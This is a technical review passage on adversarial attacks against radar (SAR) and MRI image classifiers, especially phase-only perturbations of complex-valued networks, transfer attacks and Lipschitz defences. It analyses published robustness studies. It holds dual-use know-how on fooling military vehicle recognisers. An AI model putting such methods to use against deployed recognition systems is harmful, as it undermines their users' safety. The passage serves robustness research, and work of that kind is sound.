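| Inception-ResNet-v2 to ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 86.6 | 86.7 |

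IMGS had a clear advantage only from a ResNet to either Inception network, where it beat the best rival by 5.0 to 7.2 points. When the substitute was one of the Inception networks, IMGS led Admix by 0.1 to 1.9 points. From ResNet-50 to ResNet-18, IMGS scored 96.7 per cent and lost to DIM, which is listed at 99.4. The DIM figure is marked as a white-box result, so it was probably swapped with the 97.4 in the row below, but DIM would still be ahead.

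With ResNet-18 as the substitute, most of IMGS's lead comes from the mixing. Without any filter, IMGS reached 83.4 per cent on Inception-ResNet-v2, 9.1 points more than Admix. With Inception-v3 as the substitute, unfiltered IMGS beat Admix by only 0.4 points on average. The larger gain may come from mixing phase at its own rate or from using one image instead of several, since IMGS differs from Admix in both ways.

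### One limit in two units

The algorithm that Xu and colleagues presented at a 2024 conference has a single perturbation limit, ε, with no separate limit for phase, and a single step size, ε/T for T iterations. None of its formulas wraps phase angles that fall outside their range.

Amplitude and phase have different units, so a single perturbation limit ε does not restrict them comparably. With ε = 0.06, an attack can change the phase by up to 3.4 degrees if the program stores phase in radians, but by up to 21.6 degrees if it scales the full circle to the range from 0 to 1, as programs often do with image channels. The amplitude limit is the same in both cases. To judge how strong the attack on the phase was, a reader needs to know how the phase was scaled as well as ε.

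Even with the unit fixed, the effect of a phase change on the complex value depends on the pixel's amplitude. Changing the phase of a pixel of amplitude A by an angle Δ moves its value in the complex plane by 2A·sin(Δ/2). A phase change of 0.06 radians moves a vehicle corner of amplitude 0.80 by 0.048, nearly as far as an amplitude change of 0.06 would. The same phase change moves a grass pixel of amplitude 0.03 by only 0.0018, about one thirty-third of what the amplitude limit permits.

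The physical causes also differ. At the corner, one echo dominates, and a phase shift of 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) corresponds to moving the metal about 0.15 mm along the line of sight. If the surrounding clutter has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.03, it randomly shifts the corner's phase by about 1.5 degrees (one standard deviation), so a shift of 3.4 degrees is a little unusual. On the grass, shifting every echo's phase equally would require every stalk in the cell to move 0.15 mm together, but a faint extra echo could change the cell's overall phase by the same amount without any movement. All phases are equally likely there, so no single value is suspicious.

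A network with a separate phase channel does not automatically account for the fact that a phase change moves the complex value less at dark pixels. In a shadow with amplitude 0.003, reversing the phase moves the complex value by only 0.006, but changes the phase channel by half its range. An attack can therefore use dark pixels whose phase is mostly receiver noise. That noise would be different in a second image, so the perturbation would probably not survive. Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Perturbing the Phase*, instead limit the distance between the original and changed complex values, which permits large phase changes at dark pixels and only small ones at bright pixels.

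Wrapping matters where phase jumps between π and −π. For example, an attack might raise a pixel's phase by 0.06 radians, from 3.12 to 3.18. If the program clips at π, only 0.02 of the change remains. If it neither clips nor wraps, the network receives a value outside the range of its training data. If it wraps, it stores −3.10, so the network's input changes by 6.22 although the echo's phase has changed by only 3.4 degrees.

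In this last case, an attacker could move the phase input of some pixels across almost the whole scale. If phases are evenly spread over the circle, 1.9 per cent of them lie within 0.06 radians of the jump, or about 148 pixels in an 88-by-88 crop. A limit on the change in angle would allow this, but a limit on the change in the stored value would not. Giving the network the cosine and sine of the phase instead removes the jump.

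Changing amplitude and phase independently also produces images that the radar's processor could not have formed. Suppose an attack leaves the amplitudes alone and shifts the phase of each pixel of uniform ground by 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees), up or down at random. In the MSTAR processor that Peng and colleagues simulated, about 0.2 per cent of the image's energy would fall in frequencies that the processor leaves empty. With shifts of 21.6 degrees, the share would be 7.6 per cent. A defender with the complex-valued file could detect either change.

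### A generator that works with complex numbers

Zhang and Xiong use a trained generator instead of a separate search on each image. In an ordinary generative adversarial network, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Their discriminator is a complex-valued network that they had trained beforehand. Their basic framework is a residual network, whose layers add corrections to their input.

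The generator's complex operations treat the two parts of a pixel together. Multiplying a value a + ib by a complex weight u + iv gives

(a + ib)(u + iv) = (au − bv) + i(av + bu),

so a weight of 0.5i halves the amplitude and turns the phase by 90 degrees. During training, the gradient passes back through the classifier to the generator, whose weights change to make the classifier err. Once trained, a generator of this kind needs only one pass per image and no further gradients.

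If a classifier replaces the discriminator, the generator can learn from it what causes errors. But a classifier with fixed weights does not learn to recognise unnatural images as an ordinary discriminator would, so a separate penalty on the size of the change would have to keep the output close to the original.

The generator succeeded in 76.338 per cent of targeted attacks, in which the network must choose a class that the attacker specified, and in 87.841 per cent of untargeted attacks, in which any wrong class counts. Zhang and Xiong also used substitute networks for transfer attacks and report better transfer than earlier methods. It is unclear how the generator's success rates compare with those of IMGS, because Zhang and Xiong do not name a data set in the abstract and the two methods attacked different kinds of network.

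Zhang and Xiong state that their adversarial images are closer to the clean ones, again without naming the measure in the abstract. The omission matters for complex images because measures differ in how they treat phase. SSIM or PSNR computed on amplitude is unaffected by phase, so an attack could rotate the phase of every pixel by any angle and the image would still score as a perfect copy. The squared difference between complex values can count a phase change more heavily than a deletion. Reversing the phase of the 0.80 corner moves its value by 1.60, twice as far as deleting the corner would.

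*Adversarial example generation method for SAR images based on mask extraction* (2024) describes another generative attack on MSTAR and reports an SSIM above 0.997. The attack uses an enhanced Lee filter and a brightness threshold to make a mask that restricts the perturbation. Because SSIM is averaged over windows across the image, it can understate the changes where the perturbation is applied. If the changes reach only 8 per cent of the windows, the score within those windows could be as low as about 0.96.

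Complex output does solve the problem of units, because the difference between the altered and original images is also an array of complex numbers. Adding 0.03i to a grass pixel of 0.03 raises its amplitude by 3 dB and shifts its phase by 45 degrees, while adding it to a corner pixel of 0.80 barely changes the amplitude and shifts the phase by 2 degrees. An attacker could also transform the difference to the frequency domain and set it to zero at the frequencies the processor leaves empty. This linear step would make the digital result consistent with some set of echo samples, although producing those samples in front of a radar would be much harder.

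### Which part of the change fools the network?

Neither experiment separates the effect of phase from that of amplitude. IMGS and a complex generator can each change both channels. The phase rates that Xu and colleagues compared affect how the search varies its input, and even an attack with δ₂ = 0 may alter the phase of the final image.

A simple way to test whether an attack depends on amplitude, phase or both is to swap these components between the original and attacked images. The experimenter would give the network the original amplitude A with the attacked phase φ′, and then the attacked amplitude A′ with the original phase φ. If the network misclassified the first combination about as often as the fully attacked image, the phase change would be sufficient by itself. If it misclassified neither combination often, the attack would depend on changing both together. The experimenter would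 also have to attack each channel separately, because a search restricted to phase might find changes that a joint search overlooks.

Even then, the answer would depend on the limits. For a one-step attack on a network whose loss is approximately linear, the rise in the loss is

ε · (Σ|∂loss/∂A| + Σ|∂loss/∂φ|).

Suppose the two sums are equal when phase is in radians, so that each channel contributes half. Measuring phase in full turns instead, with the same ε, makes the phase sum 2π times larger and raises its share to 86 per cent. The network is the same, and the share rises only because ε now allows a larger phase change.

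## Phase-only attacks on complex-valued networks

Limiting the change in the complex pixel value itself avoids the need to choose a unit for phase. In February 2026, Eilers and colleagues published attacks that keep every changed pixel z within a distance ε of its original value x, so that |z − x| < ε. The allowed values fill a disc around x in the complex plane. One group of attacks may use the whole disc, another may change only the phase, and a third may change only the amplitude.

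An attacker could instead treat the real and imaginary parts as two ordinary image channels, each with its own limit ε. The allowed values would then fill a square, and the attacker could change a pixel most along the diagonals, by up to 1.41ε, whereas the disc has the same limit in every direction. The diagonals have no physical meaning, because their directions depend on the processor's reference phase.

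### The gradient at a complex pixel

To decide which way to move a pixel, the attacker needs the slope of the loss with respect to a complex number. The loss is real, and a real-valued function has no derivative in the usual sense of complex analysis unless it is constant. The Wirtinger derivative gets around this by treating the real and imaginary parts as separate variables and combining their slopes:

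g = ∂l/∂z̄ = ½ (∂l/∂Re z + i · ∂l/∂Im z),

where l is the loss and the bar denotes the complex conjugate. The complex number g points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Its length is half the slope in that direction. Eilers and colleagues equate it with the full slope, but most of their attacks use only the direction, so the factor of two seldom matters.

Their complex version of FGSM moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its own g:

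z_adv = x + ε · g/|g|.

If the loss at the grass pixel −0.03 + 0.04i has slopes of 0.3 and 0.4 with respect to the pixel's real and imaginary parts, then g is 0.15 + 0.20i and g/|g| is 0.6 + 0.8i. With ε = 0.01, the pixel moves to −0.024 + 0.048i. Its amplitude rises from 0.050 to 0.054, its phase changes by about 10 degrees, and the loss rises by 0.005 if it is linear over this distance. Under the square limit, the attacker would add 0.01 to both parts and raise the loss by 0.007, but the pixel would move by 0.014 rather than 0.01.

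The iterated version works like PGD, taking steps of length α, often ε/4, and projecting back onto the disc. Eilers and colleagues also use a single-step attack from a random start and a complex-valued form of MI-FGSM.

### How far a phase may turn

The phase-only attack keeps the disc and adds the condition |z| = |x|. Turning a pixel by an angle ψ then moves it along a circle around zero, and the distance from its old value is the length of a chord:

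|x·e^(iψ) − x| = |x| · |e^(iψ) − 1| = 2|x| · |sin(ψ/2)|.

This distance never exceeds 2|x|. If 2|x| is at most ε, the attacker can therefore choose any phase (strictly, an exact half turn is excluded when 2|x| equals ε). For a brighter pixel, solving for the angle gives

|ψ| < 2 arcsin(ε / (2|x|)).

With ε = 0.01, the attack can give a pixel of amplitude 0.004 any phase, but it can change the phase of a pixel of amplitude 0.05 by at most 11.5 degrees and that of a pixel of amplitude 0.5 by at most 1.1 degrees.

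Over uniform ground with single-look speckle, the amplitude follows a Rayleigh distribution, so the fraction of free pixels is 1 − e^(−ε²/(4R)), where R is the mean intensity. The table gives this fraction for ε = 0.01.

| Root-mean-square amplitude of the ground | Pixels with free phase | Largest turn at the median amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 63% | any |
| 0.0125 | 15% | 57° |
| 0.03 | 2.7% | 23° |
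| 0.1 | 0.25% | 6.9° |

The same ε can therefore leave most or almost none of the phases free, depending on how a laboratory scales its images. Eilers and colleagues do not report their scaling, so their values of ε cannot be placed in this table.

A pixel whose phase the attacker can set freely may still allow a smaller change in complex value than a brighter pixel whose phase is restricted. At amplitude 0.004, even a half turn changes the complex value by only 0.008, while a pixel of amplitude 0.05 can use almost the full 0.01. The brighter pixel will usually have more effect on a network that receives real and imaginary parts.

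These phase rotations are also hard to recognise in individual pixels. Even at a vehicle corner of amplitude 0.5, clutter with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.03 shifts the phase by about 2.4 degrees (one standard deviation), which is more than the attack is allowed to shift it. Eilers and colleagues similarly argue that phase perturbations are hard to notice because people usually look only at the amplitude image, and the phase image is noisy even when displayed.

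The amplitude-only attack leaves every pixel's phase unchanged and limits the change in amplitude to ε. Amplitudes cannot go below zero, because a negative amplitude would reverse the pixel's phase. With ε = 0.01, a pixel at 0.05 can fall to 0.04 (−1.9 dB) or rise to 0.06 (+1.6 dB), while a pixel at 0.004 can fall to zero or rise to 0.014 (+10.9 dB). Like the additive limits used for photographs, this limit therefore allows excessively large changes in decibels on dark ground.

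### Choosing the turn

For a pixel whose phase is not free, the one-step phase attack shifts the phase by the largest permitted angle, increasing it if the imaginary part of g·x̄ is positive and decreasing it otherwise.

At a bright pixel, a phase change moves the value almost at right angles to the line joining it to zero, and an amplitude change moves it along that line. If g makes an angle θ with the line, a phase step raises a linear loss by |sin θ| times as much as an unrestricted step, and an amplitude step by |cos θ| times as much. When θ is random, both restricted steps average 64 per cent of the unrestricted gain. By this rough calculation, a one-step phase attack should be clearly weaker than an attack on the whole disc, and about as strong as an amplitude attack.

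The published rules for free pixels weaken the attack further. If g points away from zero, the attack adds g to the pixel and scales the result back to the pixel's original amplitude, so the phase change depends on the raw length of g. For a pixel of amplitude 0.004 and a perpendicular g of length 0.0004, the phase changes by only 6 degrees. Programs commonly average the loss over a batch, which would make each g 200 times smaller for a batch of 200 images.

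If g points towards zero, the attack moves the pixel along g until it meets the circle again. When g is at 100 degrees to the pixel's direction, this turns the pixel by 20 degrees. For a linear loss, the best choice would be to turn it the full 100 degrees, so that it points the same way as g. The published step achieves only 30 per cent of the gain from that full turn. Repeating the steps can correct this, because each one starts from the new phase.

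### Results on land cover and prostates

Eilers and colleagues tested the attacks on radar and medical images. The radar set, S1SLC_CVDL, contains 276,571 complex-valued patches of 100 by 100 pixels from the Sentinel-1 satellites. The patches come from three scenes, over Chicago, Houston and São Paulo, and belong to seven classes: farmland, forest, water, industrial areas and three kinds of built-up area. The radar transmitted horizontally polarised waves and recorded both the horizontal (HH) and vertical (HV) parts of the echo, so each patch has two complex channels. The medical set, FastMRI Prostate, contains complex-valued magnetic resonance scans.

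On each set they trained a ResNet and a ConvNeXt (a more recent convolutional design), each in real and complex forms, with and without adversarial training, for a total of sixteen networks. They divided each network's scores under attack by its score on clean images to compare robustness rather than accuracy.

The table lists the form that kept more of its score under unrestricted attacks.

| Data and design | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
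|---|---|---|
| Radar, ResNet | complex | complex |
| Radar, ConvNeXt | complex | complex |
| Prostate, ResNet | complex | complex |
| Prostate, ConvNeXt | real, at almost all limits | about equal |

On the radar data, both the real-valued and complex-valued networks began to lose performance at ε = 0.005, the real-valued ones faster. The performance of the prostate networks dropped sharply just above ε = 0.0001. This fiftyfold difference may only reflect how the two datasets were scaled. Even the single-step attack generally harmed the real-valued networks more than an iterated attack harmed the complex-valued ones. The discussion is inconsistent about the number of exceptions, first mentioning one case in which the real-valued network was more robust and later two.

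With a single step, phase-only attacks were weaker than unrestricted ones, as the linear estimate predicts, but with many steps they were surprisingly stronger. On the radar data, the iterated phase attacks reduced the score to zero at every limit from 0.01 upwards. The unrestricted attacks did not do this at any limit tested. Both attacks did more damage on the prostate data, where the score was in some cases already zero at 0.005. Amplitude-only attacks were generally the weakest.

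Eilers and colleagues found that adversarial training with unrestricted attacks also protected the networks against the phase and amplitude attacks. Some protection is to be expected, since every image allowed in these restricted attacks is also allowed in the unrestricted one.

### A smaller search cannot have a better optimum

The phase attack's advantage cannot come from access to better solutions, because every phase-only solution keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and is therefore also valid for the unrestricted attack. If phase-only changes can fool the network on every test image, the best unrestricted attack must too, because it can return the same images. An unrestricted attack that leaves some images correctly classified has then failed to find solutions that exist.

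Eilers and colleagues acknowledge that the phase attack is weaker in theory, but suggest that its restriction makes the search easier. Step length is one plausible reason. With α = ε/4, a pixel that starts on the wrong side of the disc needs up to eight steps to cross it, whereas a phase attack that always takes the largest permitted turn could reach the other end of its arc in two. Eilers and colleagues do not report the number or length of their steps, so it is unclear how much this contributed. If it contributed a lot, more steps would close most of the gap between the attacks.

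The argument assumes that both attacks kept to the same limit, but the published formulas leave some doubt about this. The projection after each step is centred on the current image, although the limit is defined around the original one. A step of ε/4 always stays within ε of its starting point, so a program that followed the formula literally would never correct anything. The unrestricted attack could then move a pixel by 2.5ε in ten steps, in addition to its random start. The phase attack could move it much further. At amplitude 0.05 and ε = 0.01, ten maximum turns of 11.5 degrees in the same direction would rotate a pixel by 115 degrees and move it by 0.084, more than eight times the limit.

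The formulas for ordinary real attacks use the same centre, so this is probably a notation error. Measuring the largest distance between the attacked and original pixels would be an easy check. If that distance exceeds ε, we can conclude little from the phase attack's lead about either phase or optimisation.

### What remains of the robustness comparison

If the limits held, the phase attack undermines the conclusion that complex-valued networks are more robust on the radar data, at least at the larger limits. Eilers and colleagues report that the iterated phase attacks always reached zero from 0.01 upwards, and they describe both kinds of network as highly susceptible. If this result covers both real and complex networks, neither has any robustness left at these limits. The complex networks' lead under unrestricted attacks at the same limits would then reflect only how badly the search performed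 on each kind.

Below 0.01, the complex networks' lead in robustness could still be real. But if the search fails more often on these networks, they will look more robust there as well. Running all the attacks on each image, and counting the image as successfully attacked if any of them works, would give a better estimate. Starting an unrestricted search from the phase attack's result would also help, and the search can't end with a worse result than it started with if it keeps the best image found so far.

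Dividing by the clean score can also make a network appear more robust than another even though it is less accurate both before and after the attack. If an attack lowers a real network's accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent and a complex network's from 60 to 45, the normalised scores are 0.67 for the real network and 0.75 for the complex one. The normalised curves cannot rule out such a case.

It is also unclear whether the complex and real networks were trained equally well. Eilers and colleagues trained all networks with a learning rate of 0.0001 for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Kumar (2026), in *When do complex-valued neural networks help?*, shows that comparing networks under a shared setting can mislead. On a set of radio signals, a complex network beat the best real one by 22.94 percentage points when both used the same one of 16 settings, but by only 2.46 points when each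 used its own best setting. Kumar traced the difference to a high learning rate, which permanently switched off many units in the real networks at the first training step but which the complex network tolerated. These results concern accuracy rather than robustness, and a learning rate of 0.0001 is not especially high, so they are only a reason to repeat the robustness tests with each network tuned separately.

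Kumar's description of a complex layer is also relevant. Multiplying x + iy by a complex weight a + ib is the same as applying the real matrix

| | |
|---|---|
| a | −b |
| b | a |

to the pair (x, y). A real layer with two channels may use any four numbers, whereas the complex layer has to use this pattern, which can only rotate and scale. A real network could therefore compute the same linear steps as a complex one. If complex networks do turn out to be more robust, the reason must be that the constraint leads training to better solutions, and another form of regularisation might achieve the same.

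### Robustness by design

Two older studies tried to build robustness into complex-valued networks. Yeats, Chen and Li (2021), in *Improving Gradient Regularization using Complex-Valued Neural Networks*, used gradient regularisation, which adds a penalty during training for a steep loss around each training image. A typical objective is

loss(x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓ loss(x, y)‖²,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Since a small perturbation raises the loss roughly in proportion to its slope, a flatter loss should leave the attacker less to gain. The method needs no attacked images, so it is cheaper than adversarial training with many steps.

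There is a trade-off between the penalty and accuracy, and Yeats and colleagues argue that complex-valued networks reduce it because of how their parameters enter their derivatives. Their regularised complex-valued networks did better than real-valued ones that needed similar storage and computation, and came close to real-valued networks with multi-step adversarial training. According to Duke University's *Imaginary Numbers Protect AI From Very Real Threats*, the tasks were recognising house numbers and items of clothing. The inputs were therefore ordinary photographs without phase, and the complex numbers existed only inside the network.

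The loss can be flat at the original image but rise steeply a short distance away. A gradient attack may then find no useful direction at the start and fail, even though adversarial examples exist within the perturbation limit. Researchers call this gradient masking. It could also explain why the unrestricted attacks by Eilers and colleagues were weak, though they did not test for it.

A guarantee that holds for every perturbation avoids the problem, whatever search the attacker uses. Neacșu, Ciubotaru and colleagues (2022), in *Design of Robust Complex-Valued Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, limit the network's Lipschitz constant θ, which bounds how much a change z in the input can change the output T:

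‖T(x + z) − T(x)‖ ≤ θ · ‖z‖.

Multiplying the largest stretching factors of all the layers gives an upper bound on θ, but this bound is usually far too high because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the one that the next layer stretches most. Computing θ exactly is hard, and in the complex case the formula that Neacșu and colleagues derive also requires a search over infinitely many values, whereas the real case has finitely many.

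They solve this by restricting the weights to nonnegative real numbers, apart from phase rotations. These rotations may differ between inputs in the first layer and between outputs in the last, but all weights within each middle layer must share the same rotation. For such a network, θ is the largest stretching factor of the product of the nonnegative matrices. After every training step, the method adjusts the weights to keep them nonnegative and θ below a chosen target.

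Neacșu and colleagues found no existing attack for complex-valued networks, so they extended a gradient attack for real-valued ones. They tested it on networks that remove noise from music. These networks receive the complex frequency components of short stretches of sound. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) for three of the networks, all with five layers.

| Network | Clean input (dB) | Attacked input (dB) | Loss (%) |
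|---|---|---|---|
| Real, fully connected | 26.05 | 22.87 | 12.24 |
| Complex, unconstrained | 30.19 | 22.05 | 26.96 |
| Complex, θ = 0.93 | 29.02 | 28.68 | 1.17 |

The constraint lowered the score on clean input by 1.17 dB and raised the score under attack by 6.63 dB. Without it, the complex network lost a larger percentage of its score than the real network did, as did the two other complex networks with different activation functions, which lost about 21 per cent. The unconstrained complex networks still scored between 22.05 and 23.62 dB under attack, close to the real network, so their larger percentage losses come mostly from their better scores on clean input. The normalisation problem recurs here, to the disadvantage of the complex networks.

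A Lipschitz bound θ on a classifier would also cover phase-only attacks. If the score of the true class exceeds every other score by a margin m, no perturbation with an L2 norm below m/(√2·θ) can change the decision. A limit of ε = 0.01 on each pixel of an 88-by-88 crop allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.88, so a network with θ = 1 would need a margin of 1.24. That is demanding, because a crop full of grass with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.03 has a norm of only 2.64. Eilers and colleagues also consider networks with nonnegative weights unsuitable for deep learning, and the denoising test used only five layers.

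### Would it work on vehicle images?

In the land-cover experiments, unlike in target recognition, a patch of forest or housing has no single object at its centre and is identified largely by its texture. The experiments also use two polarisations, so a network can compare phases between channels, which it cannot do with MSTAR's single channel. This comparison may be of limited use because the HH and HV echoes from crops, forest and water are usually almost uncorrelated, which makes their phase difference close to random. Buildings at an angle to the flight path are the main exception.

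A phase attack can work even when phase is uninformative, as long as the network adds complex values before it takes amplitudes. Suppose a filter sums nine grass pixels, each with amplitude 0.03 and random phase. The sum typically has an amplitude of about 0.09. With ε = 0.01, the attacker can rotate each pixel by up to 19 degrees, and if all nine rotate towards the same direction, the sum shifts that way by about 0.057. The filter's output may therefore grow by more than half without any change in the pixels' amplitudes. The same mechanism would operate on the ground around a tank, and it affects both complex-valued networks and real-valued networks that receive real and imaginary parts. A classifier that takes amplitudes first is immune to phase-only attacks.

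The attacker can change the vehicle's echo less, relative to its amplitude, than the background's. The phase of a corner with amplitude 0.80 can turn by only 0.7 degrees, which changes its complex value by little more than 1 per cent. Most of the relative change would fall on grass and shadow, so the attack would probably exploit the association between class and background that is already a problem in MSTAR.

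There is some reason to expect phase-only attacks to succeed. Chakraborty and colleagues' SurReal network recognised MSTAR vehicles from phase alone, so a complex-valued network can come to depend on phase in that dataset. Some complex-valued networks are also sensitive to a common phase rotation of all pixels. A 90-degree rotation moves the 0.80 corner by 1.13, or 113 times the limit of 0.01, and a network that misclassifies the rotated image can fail without a deliberate attack. Rotating each image to an average phase of zero beforehand does not fully solve this, because Singhal and colleagues found that it introduces artefacts when the phase distribution varies greatly with the content.

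Gunasekar and Rangarajan found that setting the phase to zero barely affected most of their hybrid networks, which is a reason to expect phase-only attacks to have less effect. But zero is only one choice of phases, and an attacker looks for the most damaging one. Gunasekar and Rangarajan also say that encoding amplitude and phase on the same qubits is sensitive to perturbations, though they did not attack any of their networks.

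A simple experiment would be to train real and complex networks on the complex MSTAR files, tune each separately, and compare the iterated phase attack with random phase changes of the same size and with rotations common to all pixels. The experiment should also run the attack within the radar's band, because independent phase changes at each pixel would put about 6 per cent of the energy outside it for ε = 0.01 on grass of 0.03. Removing that energy would generally change the amplitudes, so an attack confined to the band could not be strictly phase-only.
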